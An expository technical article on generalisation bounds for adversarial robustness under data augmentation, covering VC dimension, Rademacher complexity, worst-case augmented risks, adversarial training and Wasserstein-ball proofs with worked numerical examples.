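# Generalisation bounds for adversarial robustness under data augmentation

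## Training risk, transformed data and three meanings of "worst case"

A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how often a machine-learning model will err on new data. The limit combines the model's measured error on its training data with a term that depends on the number of training examples and on how rich the set of candidate models is. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began to develop the theory of these bounds in the 1960s. The classical version assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data.

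Researchers who study adversarial robustness drop that assumption. They examine how well a model performs when someone alters each new input in the most damaging way the rules allow, for instance by rotating a photograph or changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Developers often prepare a model for such changes by data augmentation, which means training it on transformed copies of their existing examples. Generalisation bounds for adversarial robustness under data augmentation give an upper limit on the model's error under the worst transformation, based on quantities that the developer can measure during training.

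### Risk, training risk and the simplest bound

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as the digit "8" to a scanned image. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output of the classifier with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$, and $y$ for the correct label. A loss function $\ell$ turns each prediction into a number that measures how bad it is. The zero-one loss equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk $r(\theta)$ is the expected loss on a fresh example from the data distribution $P$, so under zero-one loss it is the error rate on new data. Nobody can compute it, because $P$ is unknown. What a developer can compute is the training risk, the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

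$$\hat r(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i;\theta),y_i).$$

Most of the theory assumes that the $n$ examples are independent and all come from $P$, though Sutherland (2024) acknowledges in *Statistical Learning Theory* that this is "definitely not always true".

If a single model is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its training risk is an average of $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that sums of bounded independent variables are rarely far from their mean, and Bentkus (2004) traces later refinements of this result in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the probability that the risk exceeds the training risk by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

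A trained model was not fixed in advance, though. As Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, explains, the training procedure chose it by looking at all the examples, so its losses on those examples are no longer independent and the inequality does not apply to it directly. The standard remedy is to control every candidate model at once. Suppose the class $\Theta$ contains finitely many models, $|\Theta|$ of them. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so the chance that any model in the class looks better than it is by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $|\Theta|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Set this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class then satisfies

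$$r(\theta)\;\le\;\hat r(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Theta|+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The square root is the complexity term. For 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 0.022. So with probability at least 95% over the choice of training set, a model with 3% training error has at most about 5.2% error on new data. A million models would raise the term only to 0.029, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

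For neural networks, even the logarithm of the number of possible networks is too large to give a useful bound. A network that occupies 100 megabytes has 800 million bits, hence up to $2^{800{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. Sutherland calculates that about 28 billion examples would be needed to guarantee, with probability one half, that training gets within 20 percentage points of the best such network. With 50,000 images, a common size for research datasets, the complexity term above is about 74, which makes the bound vacuous, since no error rate exceeds 1. Part of the problem is the union bound, which treats the errors of two networks as unrelated even when the networks differ by only 0.00001 in one parameter.

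### Measuring the richness of a class

Two other measures don't count models, so they also work for infinite classes. The first is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is based on the label patterns a class can produce. A class of two-label classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the classifiers on the number line that output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single point but no pair, because no cut-off gives 1 to the smaller number and 0 to the larger. The VC dimension is 3 for circles in the plane with label 1 inside, and $d+1$ for linear classifiers with an offset in $d$ dimensions. If a class has VC dimension $v$ and $n\ge v$, the largest gap between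 risk and training risk in the class is on average at most $\sqrt{2v(\log n+1-\log v)/n}$ under zero-one loss.

Rademacher complexity takes the data distribution into account. Toss a fair coin for each example and write down $\sigma_i=+1$ or $-1$. Then look for the function in the class whose values line up best with these random signs. Let $\mathcal G$ be the class of losses, with one function $g(x,y)=\ell(f(x;\theta),y)$ for each model. Its Rademacher complexity is

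$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i,y_i)\right],$$

where "sup" means the maximum, or the least upper bound if no function attains it, and the expectation runs over both samples and signs. A class with one member scores 0, since a fixed function agrees with random signs as often as it disagrees. A class of functions that can reproduce every pattern of $+1$ and $-1$ on the sample scores 1: it can fit pure noise. For losses between 0 and 1, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model satisfies

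$$r(\theta)\le\hat r(\theta)+2\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Their proof considers the largest gap between risk and training risk over the whole class. Changing one example changes that gap by at most $1/n$, so the gap is close to its expected value with high probability by McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent variables. To bound the expected value, the proof replaces the unknown risk with the average loss on a second, hypothetical sample of $n$ examples. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the second sample leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the proof can multiply each difference in their losses by a random sign without changing the expected value. Splitting the signed sum into one part for each sample gives two Rademacher terms, which produce the factor 2 in the bound.

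For linear models with weight vectors of length at most $B$ and inputs of length at most $\rho$, the Rademacher complexity of the outputs is at most $B\rho/\sqrt n$, whatever the dimension. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, if the loss changes at most $L$ times as fast as the output, the complexity of the losses is at most $L$ times that of the outputs. For large neural networks, Rademacher bounds are often vacuous too, as Bandeira and colleagues warn. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem itself.

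### Three risks for transformed data

Let the transformation family $\mathcal A$ be the set of changes an input may undergo without changing its correct label, such as rotations of up to 60 degrees. A half turn makes a "6" into a "9", so a family for digits should not include half turns. Families can also include more elaborate changes. *RoboAug* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cuts robot arms and the objects they handle out of recorded camera images and pastes them onto synthetic backgrounds. In physical trials that changed the background, lighting and stray objects at once, three robots trained on such images succeeded 67%, 47% and 60% of the time, compared with 42%, 31% and 34% for the strongest competing method.

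Once inputs may change, "the error on new data" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity concerns who picks the transformation and when. If chance picks it, without regard to the input, the relevant quantity is the averaged augmented risk,

$$r_{\text{avg}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{a}\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f(a(x);\theta),y)\big].$$

If one transformation applies to the whole distribution, and it is the worst one, the quantity is the worst-transformation risk,

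$$r_{\text{trans}}(\theta)=\sup_{a\in\mathcal A}\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f(a(x);\theta),y)\big].$$

And if each example meets its own most harmful transformation, it is the per-example worst-case risk,

$$r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{a\in\mathcal A}\ell(f(a(x);\theta),y)\Big].$$

The three risks always satisfy $r_{\text{avg}}\le r_{\text{trans}}\le r_{\text{ex}}$. The first inequality holds because an average over transformations cannot exceed the largest value in it. The second holds because, on every example, the loss under any fixed transformation $a$ is at most the maximum loss over the family. The expected loss under $a$ is therefore at most $r_{\text{ex}}$, and since this is true for every $a$, it is true for the worst one. If the family includes the identity transformation, the ordinary risk on unaltered inputs cannot exceed $r_{\text{trans}}$ or $r_{\text{ex}}$,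 though it may be above or below $r_{\text{avg}}$.

To see the differences, suppose the population consists of ten equally likely images, the family consists of three equally likely rotations, and a classifier errs as follows.

| Rotation | Images with an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 2, 3 | 0.2 |
| Third | 3, 4, 5 | 0.3 |

The averaged augmented risk is $(0.1+0.2+0.3)/3=0.2$. The third rotation has the highest risk, so the worst-transformation risk is 0.3. An adversary who chooses a rotation for each image can produce an error on images 1 to 5, so the per-example worst-case risk is 0.5.

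If the first rotation instead fails only on image 3, the second on images 3 and 4, and the third on images 3, 4 and 5 as before, the error rates in the last column and the first two risks stay the same, but the per-example worst-case risk falls to 0.3. This risk therefore depends on whether the transformations fail on the same images, as well as on their separate error rates. With $k$ equally likely transformations, the error rates still limit $r_{\text{ex}}$ to at most $k$ times $r_{\text{avg}}$ (here $3\times0.2=0.6$), because a maximum of non-negative losses cannot exceed their sum. No such limit exists for an infinite family.

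The averaged augmented risk describes photographs taken by many people who hold their cameras at random angles. The worst-transformation risk describes a move to one new environment. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) gives the examples of an image classifier used in a different hospital and a self-driving car in a different city. The worst-transformation risk also covers attackers who must choose one transformation before they see the inputs, such as someone who prints one sticker meant to confuse a vision system wherever it appears. The per-example worst-case risk covers an attacker who sees each image before deciding how to alter it. "Robust error" usually means this third risk, and most of the bounds for adversarial robustness concern it.

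Per-example worst-case risk can be much higher than ordinary risk. In 2022 Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, trained a small network on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset without augmentation. It classified 99.2% of upright test digits correctly, but only 28.9% were classified correctly at all five rotations of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the corresponding figures were 88.5% and 15.3%. Adding copies rotated by 60 degrees to the training data raised worst-case accuracy to 93.6% on MNIST and 49.0% on CIFAR-10.

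### Training against the worst case

Each risk has a counterpart on the training sample, and a developer may minimise any of them. Training on transformed copies in the ordinary way minimises the averaged version. Montasser and colleagues study a rule that minimises the training error under the worst single transformation. Adversarial training goes after the third, the worst-case training risk:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\,\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\,\ell(f(a(x_i);\theta),y_i).$$

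The procedure searches for the transformation of each example that most raises the current model's loss, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those transformed examples, and repeats. If some model can reach zero error on every copy under a finite family of transformations, the choice of objective matters little, because all three training risks are zero for that model. The objectives diverge when the best attainable error is above zero.

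The inner maximum is easy to find for five rotations, because one can try them all. For small changes to thousands of pixels, finding it exactly is impractical, so developers use a local search such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that increases the loss and pulls them back whenever the change grows too large. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) stresses that such a search only approximates the true maximum. A search that misses the worst change underestimates the training risk, and a theorem that holds for the exact maximum gives no guarantee when this estimate is used instead. In *Squared $\ell_2$ Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) accordingly describe adversarial training as limited because it assumes that the family of transformations can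 be enumerated.

Some proofs treat the adversary as a shift of the data distribution, to a "pseudo-distribution" in which every example has already moved to its most harmful version. They need a way to measure how far a distribution has moved, and the common choice is the Wasserstein distance. Picture a distribution as a heap of sand and ask for the cheapest way to reshape it into another heap, where moving a grain costs its mass times the distance it travels. In symbols,

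$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\big[d(x,x')\big],$$

where $d$ is a distance between inputs and $\gamma$ ranges over all transport plans, that is, all ways of pairing the mass of $P$ with the mass of $Q$. If half the mass sits at 0 and half at 1, and the second half has to go to 3, the cost is $0.5\times2=1$. A Wasserstein ball around $P$ is the set of all distributions within a given cost of it.

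Any transformation $a$ defines a transport plan that moves each $x$ to $a(x)$, so the Wasserstein distance between the original and transformed distributions is at most the average of $d(x,a(x))$. The distance can be much smaller than this average. If half the mass is at 0 and half at 1, and the transformation swaps the two points, every example moves a distance of 1, but the distribution stays the same, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.

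### Why copies do not raise the sample size

Augmentation enlarges a training set without adding independent images. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) builds training sets of 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with varying proportions of independent and altered images. One set consists of 10,000 independent images and four altered versions of each. The finite-class bound assumes independent examples, so $n=10{,}000$ for this set. Using $n=50{,}000$ would wrongly reduce the complexity term to less than half its size.

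Hoeffding's inequality requires independent variables, but copies of one image are not independent. *Gaussian and Non-Gaussian Universality of Data Augmentation* (Huang et al., 2022) identifies this dependence as the complication in any quantitative analysis of augmentation. In the extreme case, duplicating every image a thousand times without altering it leaves the training risk unchanged and adds no information about other images, but a formula that counts the duplicates would shrink the complexity term by a factor of more than thirty.

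Real copies fall somewhere between duplicates and fresh images. Suppose that, for a fixed model, the losses on two copies of the same image have correlation $c$, and that there are $k$ copies of each of $n$ images. The average loss over all $nk$ copies then varies as much as an average over

$$\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)c}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 images, 100 copies of each and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to about 1,247, a long way from 100,000. More copies would never push it past $n/c$, which is 1,250.

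Measurements on a neural network are consistent with this. *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error* (2021) reports how much the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, varies between small batches of data. With the batch size fixed at 16, using more copies per image meant fewer distinct images and a more variable gradient. With 16 distinct images in every batch, adding copies hardly changed the variability, whereas adding independent examples would have reduced it in proportion. The network was untrained, so the correlation between copies may differ later in training.

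As the number of random copies grows, the average loss over them approaches the exact average over all transformations of the training images. *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* (2022) compares training on sampled copies with training on the exact average, using linear regression on MNIST with shifted digits. With few training images, even a set fifty times the original size performed worse than the exact average. The gap closed as the number of original images grew. Huang et al. find that augmentation raises the effective sample size in some set-ups but not in others, and that it increases variance for some estimators.

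A safe bound therefore treats an image and all its copies as one observation. For a fixed model, each image contributes one number between 0 and 1, which is the average loss over its copies, or the maximum loss if the target is the per-example worst-case risk. These numbers are independent because the images are, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with $n$ equal to the number of original images. A proof that uses a sample size larger than $n$ must show how much independent information the extra copies add.

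## Proofs that replace the adversary by a shifted distribution

One way to bound the risk under attack is to treat the altered inputs as examples from a second distribution and limit its distance from the original data distribution. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2019) used this approach in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* to bound the per-example worst-case risk. They adapted a framework that Lee and Raginsky (2017) developed in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* for data that drift between training and use, with no attacker.

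### From an adversary to a pseudo-distribution

Let $N(x)$ be the set of inputs that the adversary may substitute for $x$. Tu and colleagues take $N(x)=\{x+b: b\in\mathcal B\}$, where $\mathcal B$ is a fixed set of changes, for instance all changes of at most 8/255 of full brightness per pixel. As before, $g(x,y)=\ell(f(x;\theta),y)$ is the loss of the model with parameters $\theta$. Define the map

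$$T_\theta(x,y)=(x^*,y),\qquad x^*\in\arg\max_{x'\in N(x)}g(x',y).$$

It moves each example to its most harmful neighbour and leaves the label alone. To draw an example from the pseudo-distribution $P'$, draw one from $P$ and apply the map. Mathematicians call $P'$ the pushforward of $P$ under $T_\theta$. The key lemma takes one line:

$$r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_P\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}g(x',y)\Big]=\mathbb E_P\big[g(T_\theta(x,y))\big]=\mathbb E_{P'}\big[g(x,y)\big].$$

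The worst-case risk on $P$ is the ordinary risk on $P'$. In the earlier example of ten images and three rotations, $P'$ contains images 1 to 5 at rotations where the classifier fails, and the ordinary risk on $P'$ is 0.5.

The lemma requires a most harmful neighbour to exist. One exists if $N(x)$ is closed and bounded and the loss is upper semicontinuous, which means that wherever the loss jumps, it takes the higher value at the jump. The 2018 preprint by Tu and colleagues required $\mathcal B$ to be closed, convex and symmetric. The 2019 version requires only that $\mathcal B$ not be empty, which is not enough because the loss may keep rising towards an edge that the adversary can approach but not reach. The choice of neighbour must also be measurable, that is, regular enough for expectations over $P'$ to be defined. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) shows that the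 worst-case risk can be undefined for badly behaved losses and reports that overlooking this has led to incorrect proofs. For closed, bounded neighbourhoods and upper semicontinuous losses, standard selection theorems give a measurable choice.

The lemma does not finish the proof, because $P'$ depends on the model, which in turn depends on the training data. Tu and colleagues therefore look for a single set of distributions that contains $P'$ for every model.

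A Wasserstein ball is such a set. Measure the distance between labelled examples by the distance between the inputs, plus 1 if the labels differ. Let $\varepsilon$ be the length of the largest change in $\mathcal B$. The map $T_\theta$ moves no example further than $\varepsilon$, and the Wasserstein distance is at most the average distance moved, so

$$W_1(P,P')\le\mathbb E_P\big[d(x,x^*)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

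Whatever the model, $P'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $P$. Hence

$$r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)\;\le\;r_{\text{ball}}(\theta)=\sup_{Q:\,W_1(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q\big[g(x,y)\big].$$

Choosing a model to minimise the largest risk over such a set is called distributionally robust optimisation. Lee and Raginsky had already proved bounds for $r_{\text{ball}}$.

### Trading distance against loss

A supremum over infinitely many distributions looks harder to handle than the original problem. A duality theorem by Rui Gao and Anton Kleywegt reduces it to a minimum over a single number $\lambda\ge0$. Writing $z$ for a labelled example $(x,y)$,

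$$r_{\text{ball}}(\theta)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb E_P[\varphi_\lambda(z)]\big\},\qquad \varphi_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\big\{g(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')\big\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of distance. The adversary may move $z$ anywhere, and $\varphi_\lambda(z)$ is the highest loss it can achieve after subtracting $\lambda$ times the distance moved. At $\lambda=0$ there is no penalty, so $\varphi_\lambda$ equals the highest loss anywhere. When $\lambda$ is large enough, no move raises the loss by more than the penalty, and $\varphi_\lambda(z)=g(z)$.

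The upper bound in the theorem is easy to prove. By the definition of $\varphi_\lambda$, every pair of points satisfies $g(z')\le\varphi_\lambda(z)+\lambda d(z,z')$. For any $Q$ in the ball, averaging this inequality over an optimal transport plan from $P$ to $Q$ shows that the risk on $Q$ is at most $\mathbb E_P[\varphi_\lambda(z)]+\lambda\varepsilon$. Gao and Kleywegt proved the harder half for upper semicontinuous losses, showing that minimising this bound over $\lambda\ge 0$ gives exactly the worst-case risk over the ball.

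The formula also suggests a training method. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, fix $\lambda$ in advance and minimise the average of $\varphi_\lambda$ over the training examples. With a smooth loss and a squared distance, a large $\lambda$ ensures that the function maximised over $z'$ has a single peak, so an ordinary gradient method can find the worst $z'$. But a large $\lambda$ also heavily penalises movement away from the training example, and Tu and colleagues point out that the method can therefore achieve only limited robustness. Lee and Raginsky suggest running it on a grid of values of $\lambda$ to approximate the full problem.

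### The bound and its terms

Tu and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The space of labelled examples has a finite diameter $D$.
- Every loss is upper semicontinuous and lies between 0 and $M$.
- For every loss $g$ and point $z$ there is a finite slope $\lambda_{g,z}$ such that $g(z')-g(z)\le\lambda_{g,z}\,d(z,z')$ for all $z'$.

The last condition is weaker than the usual Lipschitz condition, which requires a single slope $L$ for all points and losses. A loss that steps from 0 to 1 violates the usual condition but satisfies the weaker one if the region where the loss is 1 is closed, because the slope $1/s$ works for a point at distance $s$ from that region.

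The proof begins with the multiplier $\hat\lambda$ that is optimal for the training sample. Inserting $\hat\lambda$ into the dual formula for the true distribution, where it may not be optimal, can only raise the value. The term $\hat\lambda\varepsilon$ then appears in both the true and the training version of $r_{\text{ball}}$ and cancels from their difference. What remains is the expected value of $\varphi_{\hat\lambda}$ minus its average over the sample. That is an ordinary generalisation gap, and the Rademacher argument from the previous section covers it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

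$$r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)\le\hat r(\theta)+\min_{\lambda\ge0}\{\lambda\varepsilon+\psi(\lambda)\}+\frac{24\,\mathfrak C(\mathcal G)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{12\sqrt\pi\,\Lambda_\varepsilon D}{\sqrt n}+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat r(\theta)$ is the training risk on unaltered examples, and $\psi(\lambda)$ is the average of $\varphi_\lambda(z_i)-g(z_i)$ over the training set, which is the adversary's average net gain when the multiplier is $\lambda$. The quantity $\mathfrak C(\mathcal G)$ measures the richness of the loss class by the size of its covers, which the next subsection explains. The quantity $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ is the width of the range in which the optimal multiplier can fall across all losses in the class and all samples, and it is at most $M/\varepsilon$. The last term accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

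A simpler version of the theorem replaces the minimum by $\lambda^+\varepsilon$, where $\lambda^+$ is the smallest penalty per unit of distance at which moving a training example never raises the loss by more than the penalty for the move. Tu and colleagues propose adding $\lambda^+$, which depends on the model and the data, to the training objective. They describe its exact value as intractable and would use an upper bound instead.

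According to Tu and colleagues, Lee and Raginsky's first bound grew without limit as the radius shrank to zero. Lee and Raginsky's later version avoids this by assuming that all losses are $L$-Lipschitz, and it has $L$ where the newer bound has $\Lambda_\varepsilon$. Under this assumption $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ is at most $L$, so the newer bound is never worse.

Tu and colleagues also stress that their extra term vanishes at $\varepsilon=0$, which recovers the ordinary bound. This happens because a large multiplier on distance then adds nothing to the formula, so the same large multiplier works for every loss. The term generally does not vanish for a small positive radius, because the optimal multiplier is 0 for a constant loss and close to the maximum slope for a steep one, and $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ has to span both.

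$L$-Lipschitz losses also allow a much shorter proof. Moving an input by at most $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by at most $L\varepsilon$, so $r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)\le r(\theta)+L\varepsilon$, and any ordinary bound on $r(\theta)$ completes the proof. Duality uses a slope measured at the training examples instead of $L$, the steepest slope anywhere.

For neural networks, Tu and colleagues use the ramp loss. It equals 1 if the network's score for the correct label does not exceed the best rival score, falls in a straight line as the lead grows, and reaches 0 at a lead of $\gamma$. It is never below the zero-one loss. Suppose that inputs have length at most $R$, that the widest layer (counting the input) has $W$ units, and that the activation functions are 1-Lipschitz and map 0 to 0, as the common ReLU does. Let $s_i$ limit the spectral norm of the $i$-th weight matrix, the largest factor by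 which the matrix stretches a vector, and let $b_i$ limit its Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of its squared entries. The complexity term $24\,\mathfrak C(\mathcal G)/\sqrt n$ then becomes

$$\frac{288\,RW}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\prod_i s_i\,\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{b_i/s_i}\Big)^2,$$

with $D=2R+1$ and $M=1$ in the other terms. The slope $\lambda^+$ is at most the larger of two numbers: $2/\gamma$ times the product of the spectral norms, and a term for the gain from switching an example's label.

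The constants are large. For a single layer with 784 inputs, 60,000 training images and $R$, $\gamma$, $s_1$ and $b_1$ all equal to 1, the complexity term is about 922, while the loss cannot exceed 1.

### Why covers of the original class suffice

The adversary replaces each loss $g$ by its maximum over a neighbourhood. The class of these maxima can be richer than the original class by some measures. For some classes, a small VC dimension gives no guarantee against an adversary, as the section on combinatorial proofs explains. Tu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring richness in the sup norm, $\|g-g'\|_\infty$, the largest difference between two losses at any point of the space.

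A cover of $\mathcal G$ at scale $u$ is a list of functions such that every loss in $\mathcal G$ is within $u$ of some function on the list, at every point. Let $\mathcal N(\mathcal G,u)$ be the length of the shortest such list. If $g$ and $g'$ differ by at most $u$ everywhere, then $g\le g'+u$, so the supremum of $g$ over any set is at most the supremum of $g'$ plus $u$. The same holds with the roles exchanged. For every set $S$, therefore,

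$$\Big|\sup_S g-\sup_S g'\Big|\le\|g-g'\|_\infty.$$

Taking the maximum over $N(x)$ of each function on the list gives a cover of the worst-case loss class at the same scale and with the same number of functions. Dudley's entropy integral bounds the Rademacher complexity of a class by $12/\sqrt n$ times the integral of $\sqrt{\log\mathcal N}$ over all scales, where $\mathcal N$ is the size of the smallest cover at each scale.

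The functions $\varphi_\lambda$ involve the multiplier as well as the loss, and two of them differ by at most $\|g-g'\|_\infty+D|\lambda-\lambda'|$. The proof needs a second list for the possible values of $\lambda$, and this list produces the term with $\Lambda_\varepsilon D$. Splitting the scale between the two lists explains the $u/2$ in the definition

$$\mathfrak C(\mathcal G)=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\log\mathcal N(\mathcal G,u/2)}\,du.$$

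The argument needs losses that are close at every point the adversary can reach. Two losses can agree on all training examples and still differ at a neighbouring point, so the smaller covers that compare functions only on the sample are not enough. Lee and Raginsky chose sup-norm covers for the same reason, since a shifted distribution can put mass where the training data have none. Sup-norm covers also rule out the zero-one loss for infinite classes. Any two different functions with values 0 and 1 are at distance 1 in the sup norm, so a cover at a smaller scale needs a separate element for every function.

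The sup-norm argument also works without any Wasserstein ball. Applied directly to the worst-case loss class, it gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every model,

$$r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)\le\hat r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)+\frac{24}{\sqrt n}\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\log\mathcal N(\mathcal G,u)}\,du+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat r_{\text{ex}}$ is the worst-case training risk. This is never larger than the bound of Tu and colleagues. The worst-case training risk is at most the sum of their first two terms, because the lemma about the ball holds for the training sample too. The integral is half of $\mathfrak C(\mathcal G)$, and there is no term for the multiplier. Against a per-example adversary, then, the detour through the ball costs something and gains only a form of the bound that does not mention the worst-case training risk, which is hard to compute exactly.

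### How much the ball overstates the threat

A Wasserstein ball limits the average distance mass moves, whereas the adversary faces a limit on every example. Suppose labels cannot change, and the loss is 0 near the data and 1 at every point at least 1 away from all the data. An adversary who can move each input by 0.1 cannot increase the loss, so the per-example worst-case risk is 0. But the Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 contains a distribution that leaves nine tenths of the mass in place and moves one tenth a distance of 1, to points where the loss is 1. The average distance is 0.1, and the risk is 0.1.

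The dual formula gives the same number. At each data point $\varphi_\lambda=\max(0,1-\lambda)$, so the bound is the minimum of $0.1\lambda+\max(0,1-\lambda)$, which is 0.1, at $\lambda=1$. No amount of data would close the gap between this bound and the adversary's true power.

Lee and Raginsky used the ball because it allows a little mass to move a long way. In one of their examples, data are uniform between 0 and 1, and a learner chooses between a model with constant loss 1 and a model with loss 0 below 1 and a very large loss $\alpha$ from 1 upwards. Ordinary training always picks the second model, which fails badly if the data drift slightly to the right. Training against a ball rejects that model if some training example is close enough to 1 for the adversary to move a bit of its mass to 1. With $\alpha=100$, a radius of 0.002 and 20 training examples, this happens with probability $1-0.8^{20}$,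 or about 99%. This is sensible protection against drift, but it penalises a model for attacks that a per-example adversary cannot carry out.

A further problem is that the distance Tu and colleagues use for neural networks counts a label change as a distance of 1, although their adversary never changes labels. For any classifier, giving a wrong label to every correctly classified example therefore produces a distribution within a ball of radius 1 on which the risk is 1. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, and if these run from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 in each has Euclidean length 1.74. Since this exceeds 1, $r_{\text{ball}}$ equals 1 for every classifier under this standard attack, before any complexity term is added. Assigning a larger distance to label changes, or rescaling the images, removes the problem.

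Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may be loose, mainly because they take the worst distribution in the ball to avoid computing the transport map. They expect better results for simple problems where the map can be derived directly. They also attribute the looseness to the covering numbers, which make the bound depend on the dimension of the data. For linear support vector machines with weight vectors of length at most $B$ and inputs of length at most $\rho$, their complexity term is $144B\rho\sqrt d/\sqrt n$ in $d$ dimensions. The Rademacher bound for the same class without an adversary is $2B\rho/\sqrt n$, which is about 2,000 times smaller for images with 784 pixels. They speculate that using Rademacher complexity directly might remove the dependence on dimension.

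They also observe that the term with $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ shrinks once the adversary is strong enough, which they find intuitive because all models may look equally bad under a strong attack. But the decrease begins only when $\lambda^+\varepsilon\ge M$, and by then the simpler version of their bound already exceeds the largest possible loss.

### Rotations and other large transformations

The ball is much too big for rotations. Suppose an image of 784 pixels shows a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Shifting the stroke sideways by one pixel switches 40 pixels between black and white, which moves the image a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$. Rotating the stroke by 60 degrees about its middle leaves only a pixel or two in place and moves the image about as far. Erasing the stroke moves the image only $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$. A ball large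 enough to contain the rotated images therefore also contains a distribution of blank images, on which no classifier can do better than guessing.

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, face the same obstacle with a different kind of bound. Their bound assumes that the trained model's loss changes little when the training inputs are perturbed, and it does not depend on the richness of the model class. It covers all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance. They warn that it becomes vacuous for large distances, such as when photographs are redrawn as cartoons and most pixels change. It also becomes loose for small distances. For perturbations of at most $r$ per pixel, it contains the factor $(2d)^{2D_1/r^2+1}$ under a square root, where $D_1$ is the diameter of the data with distances summed over pixels. With $d=784$,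 $D_1=100$ and $r=0.1$, this factor is $1568^{20001}$.

For a general transformation family $\mathcal A$, let $N(x)=\{a(x):a\in\mathcal A\}$. If a measurable maximiser exists, the map $T_\theta$ is defined as before, and the worst-case risk on $P$ still equals the ordinary risk on $P'$. The lemma is therefore a starting point for the bounds with a consistency penalty in the next section. The inequality for the sup-norm cover holds for any set, so the direct bound above applies unchanged to rotations. $P'$ still lies in a ball if the radius is the largest distance that any transformation moves any image, but the bound is useless at that radius.

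### Exact balls and small perturbations

For small perturbations, the $W_\infty$ ball matches the adversary exactly. The $W_\infty$ distance between two distributions is the greatest distance that any mass has to travel under the best transport plan, whereas $W_1$ is the average distance. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) informally describes one distribution as within $\varepsilon$ of another if it can be produced by moving each point of the other by at most $\varepsilon$. In the example with loss 1 at distance 1, the $W_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1 correctly gives a risk of 0.

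In the literature, an adversary may follow a fixed map, choose at random among nearby points, or pick any distribution in the $W_\infty$ ball for each label. Each option is at least as powerful as the one before. Pydi and Jog derive conditions under which the resulting risks equal the expected maximum loss. Because the supremum over the $W_\infty$ ball equals the per-example worst-case risk, a proof of a generalisation bound still has to control the class of worst-case losses by other means.

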